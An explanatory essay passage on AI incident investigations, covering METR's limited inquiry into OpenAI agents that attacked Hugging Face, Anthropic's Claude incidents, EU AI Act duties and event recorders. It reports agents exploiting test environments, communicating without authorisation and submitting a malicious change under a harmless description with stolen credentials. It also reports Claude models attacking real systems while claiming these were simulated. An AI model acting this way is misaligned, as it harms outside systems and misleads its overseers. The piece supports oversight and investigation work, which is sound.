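The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, their concealment and collaboration, and the role of the test itself. They excluded everything else, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

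The investigators' limited access would also have made the training question hard to answer. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting a model that has broken into another company is sensible, but it rules out the most direct experiments.

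In its own report, OpenAI describes cases in which training rewarded agents for solutions that depended on exploiting their environment. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software instead gained access to the original and copied it. Over part of the training, agents probed their environment more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI thinks this communication may have developed from training agents to work together using an official tool.

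This causal account is plausible because training is supposed to make rewarded behaviour more common, but by Zeller's standard it is still a hypothesis. OpenAI could test it by training two similar models, one with the faulty rewards and one without, and seeing whether only the first tries to leave its test environment. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

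Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the relevant instruction in general terms, but outsiders would need the exact wording to test whether a clearer prompt would have kept the agents within bounds.

### Investigators that depend on AI

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, since many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript and about 100 working years for all of them.

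The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of that output against the transcripts.

The mistakes caught included one agent overlooking a large amount of data while preparing a chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour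 sound too serious, because other agents had approved it.

METR found no specific case in which an analyst lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Using a different company's model as the analyst might reduce the risk that it shares a bias with the model under investigation, but would not prevent ordinary mistakes. A team could also plant a few known events in the transcripts and measure how many the analysts find. METR is less certain about what happened in this incident than it would be for a simpler one that people could investigate by hand, but says it could not have covered so much material in the time without AI.

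Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for its own incidents. On 30 July, it reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, but its AI-assisted search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while preparing material for an upcoming outside investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

### Testing what a model said it believed

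Anthropic's incidents also show why investigators want to run the model. In its July account, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The evidence was mainly that Claude kept saying so in its reasoning. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed the attacks to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

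The later assessment tested the original explanation by *resampling*. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the systems were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have stopped it. With clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it did not meaningfully change its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

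In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating clearly which systems are in scope might therefore prevent the Opus incident, but for Mythos 5, a clearer statement that the internet is real might not be enough.

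Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Its analysis of the models' internals gave only weak evidence about whether they matched those statements. Anthropic also found no definitive cause of the biased reasoning in training. Such reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, but adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it.

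### Who decides what investigators may ask

A few weeks before its report on OpenAI, METR proposed a more thorough kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked companies in July 2026 to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

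METR wants investigators to find out what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to identify what in training caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address those causes. Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data and observing how a retrained model behaves.

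A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also supports quicker, narrower ones that establish basic facts. Its work at OpenAI was closer to the narrow kind and did not cover the training question, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or what else the agents would have been willing to do.

Another objection concerns METR's editorial independence. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and METR accepted some of them. METR took no payment, but it relied on OpenAI for access and computing.

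METR says it was aware that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond the removals identified in the report. This disclosure helps readers judge the findings, but they still can't know what METR would have found on the questions it was not allowed to investigate.

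In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB chose its own questions and examined Uber's supervision as well as its software. Some officials have sought similar leverage over OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked the company for more information about the Hugging Face incident, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Officials can use legal powers to force a company to hand over records, but the people who receive them also need the skill and computing power to interpret them.

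Anthropic has offered METR better terms for its own incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. These terms would allow a deeper investigation, but the company still decides whether to offer them.

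### What EU law would require

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in some products that already need safety approval. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

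The postponed part of the Act contains Articles 12 and 14 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a later part of the Act, with a general start date of 2 August 2026. But they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a faulty data feed deletes degrees from foreign universities. A well-qualified applicant gets a low rank, and the employer rejects her.

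| Article | Duty | What it might reveal about the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically | The degree was missing from the model's input, if the log includes inputs |
| 14: human oversight | The design must let people understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it | The recruiter could notice the odd ranking and ignore it |
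| 72: monitoring after sale | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Applicants with foreign degrees consistently get low ranks |
| 73: serious incidents | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | The feed deleted the degree, if the investigation reaches that far |
| 86: explanation to affected people | The employer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the applicant asks | The ranking counted against her because it found few qualifications |

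Only Article 73 comes close to requiring a failure explanation. It applies when an incident leads, for example, to death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The rejected applicant's case might count if it involved unlawful discrimination. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It usually has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but less time for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.

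The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A quick repair can destroy evidence, so an engineer who has to act immediately should keep a copy of the faulty version and its data.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require a diagnosis of faults. It leaves most of the logs' content open. It sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match, only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. A log of rankings without the data behind them would be more likely to comply than to help an engineer find a faulty data feed.

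The recruiter's duties under Article 14 are closer to an operator's than an engineer's. The article mentions tools for interpreting outputs and the risk of overreliance, but a recruiter can reject a bad ranking without knowing how it arose. Monitoring under Article 72 could lead to a failure explanation if the provider investigates why people with foreign degrees rank low. Merely adjusting their scores would hide the fault.

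The explanation the applicant receives under Article 86 could be accurate and still leave out the fault, because it would tell her why the system ranked her low given the input it had. But it might help expose the problem, since she knows she has a degree and can complain that the system missed it.

These five duties would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the Act generally excludes testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI's research model was not a high-risk product. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models also include a duty to report serious incidents, but that duty does not itself let outsiders investigate them.

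### Event recorders for robots

Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators don't have to rely on whatever the airline saved. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. It covers the robot's sensor data, its movements and its control software's decisions.

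United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires these cars to record events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The records help to establish whether the driver or the software was in control.

In the Tempe crash, the narrower record would have shown that Uber's software was driving, but not that it kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder could have preserved that sequence, as Uber's logs did. Neither would necessarily have covered the operator's distraction or Uber's supervision of her, so investigators would still have needed video from inside the car and the company's documents.

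More complete recorders need a lot of storage for continuous sensor data, and one on a home robot would record private conversations and visitors. A designer can limit both problems by overwriting old data unless an accident occurs, as long as the recorder detects the accident. This works better for a collision than for a slow failure, such as a care robot that gradually stops reminding a patient to take medicine.

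For software agents, a useful recorder would store the exact model version, each input and output, and the time of every action, somewhere the agents cannot write to. Most of the transcripts METR received gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A better recorder would have made these estimates unnecessary, but the investigators would still have needed permission to run the model in order to test why an agent acted as it did.
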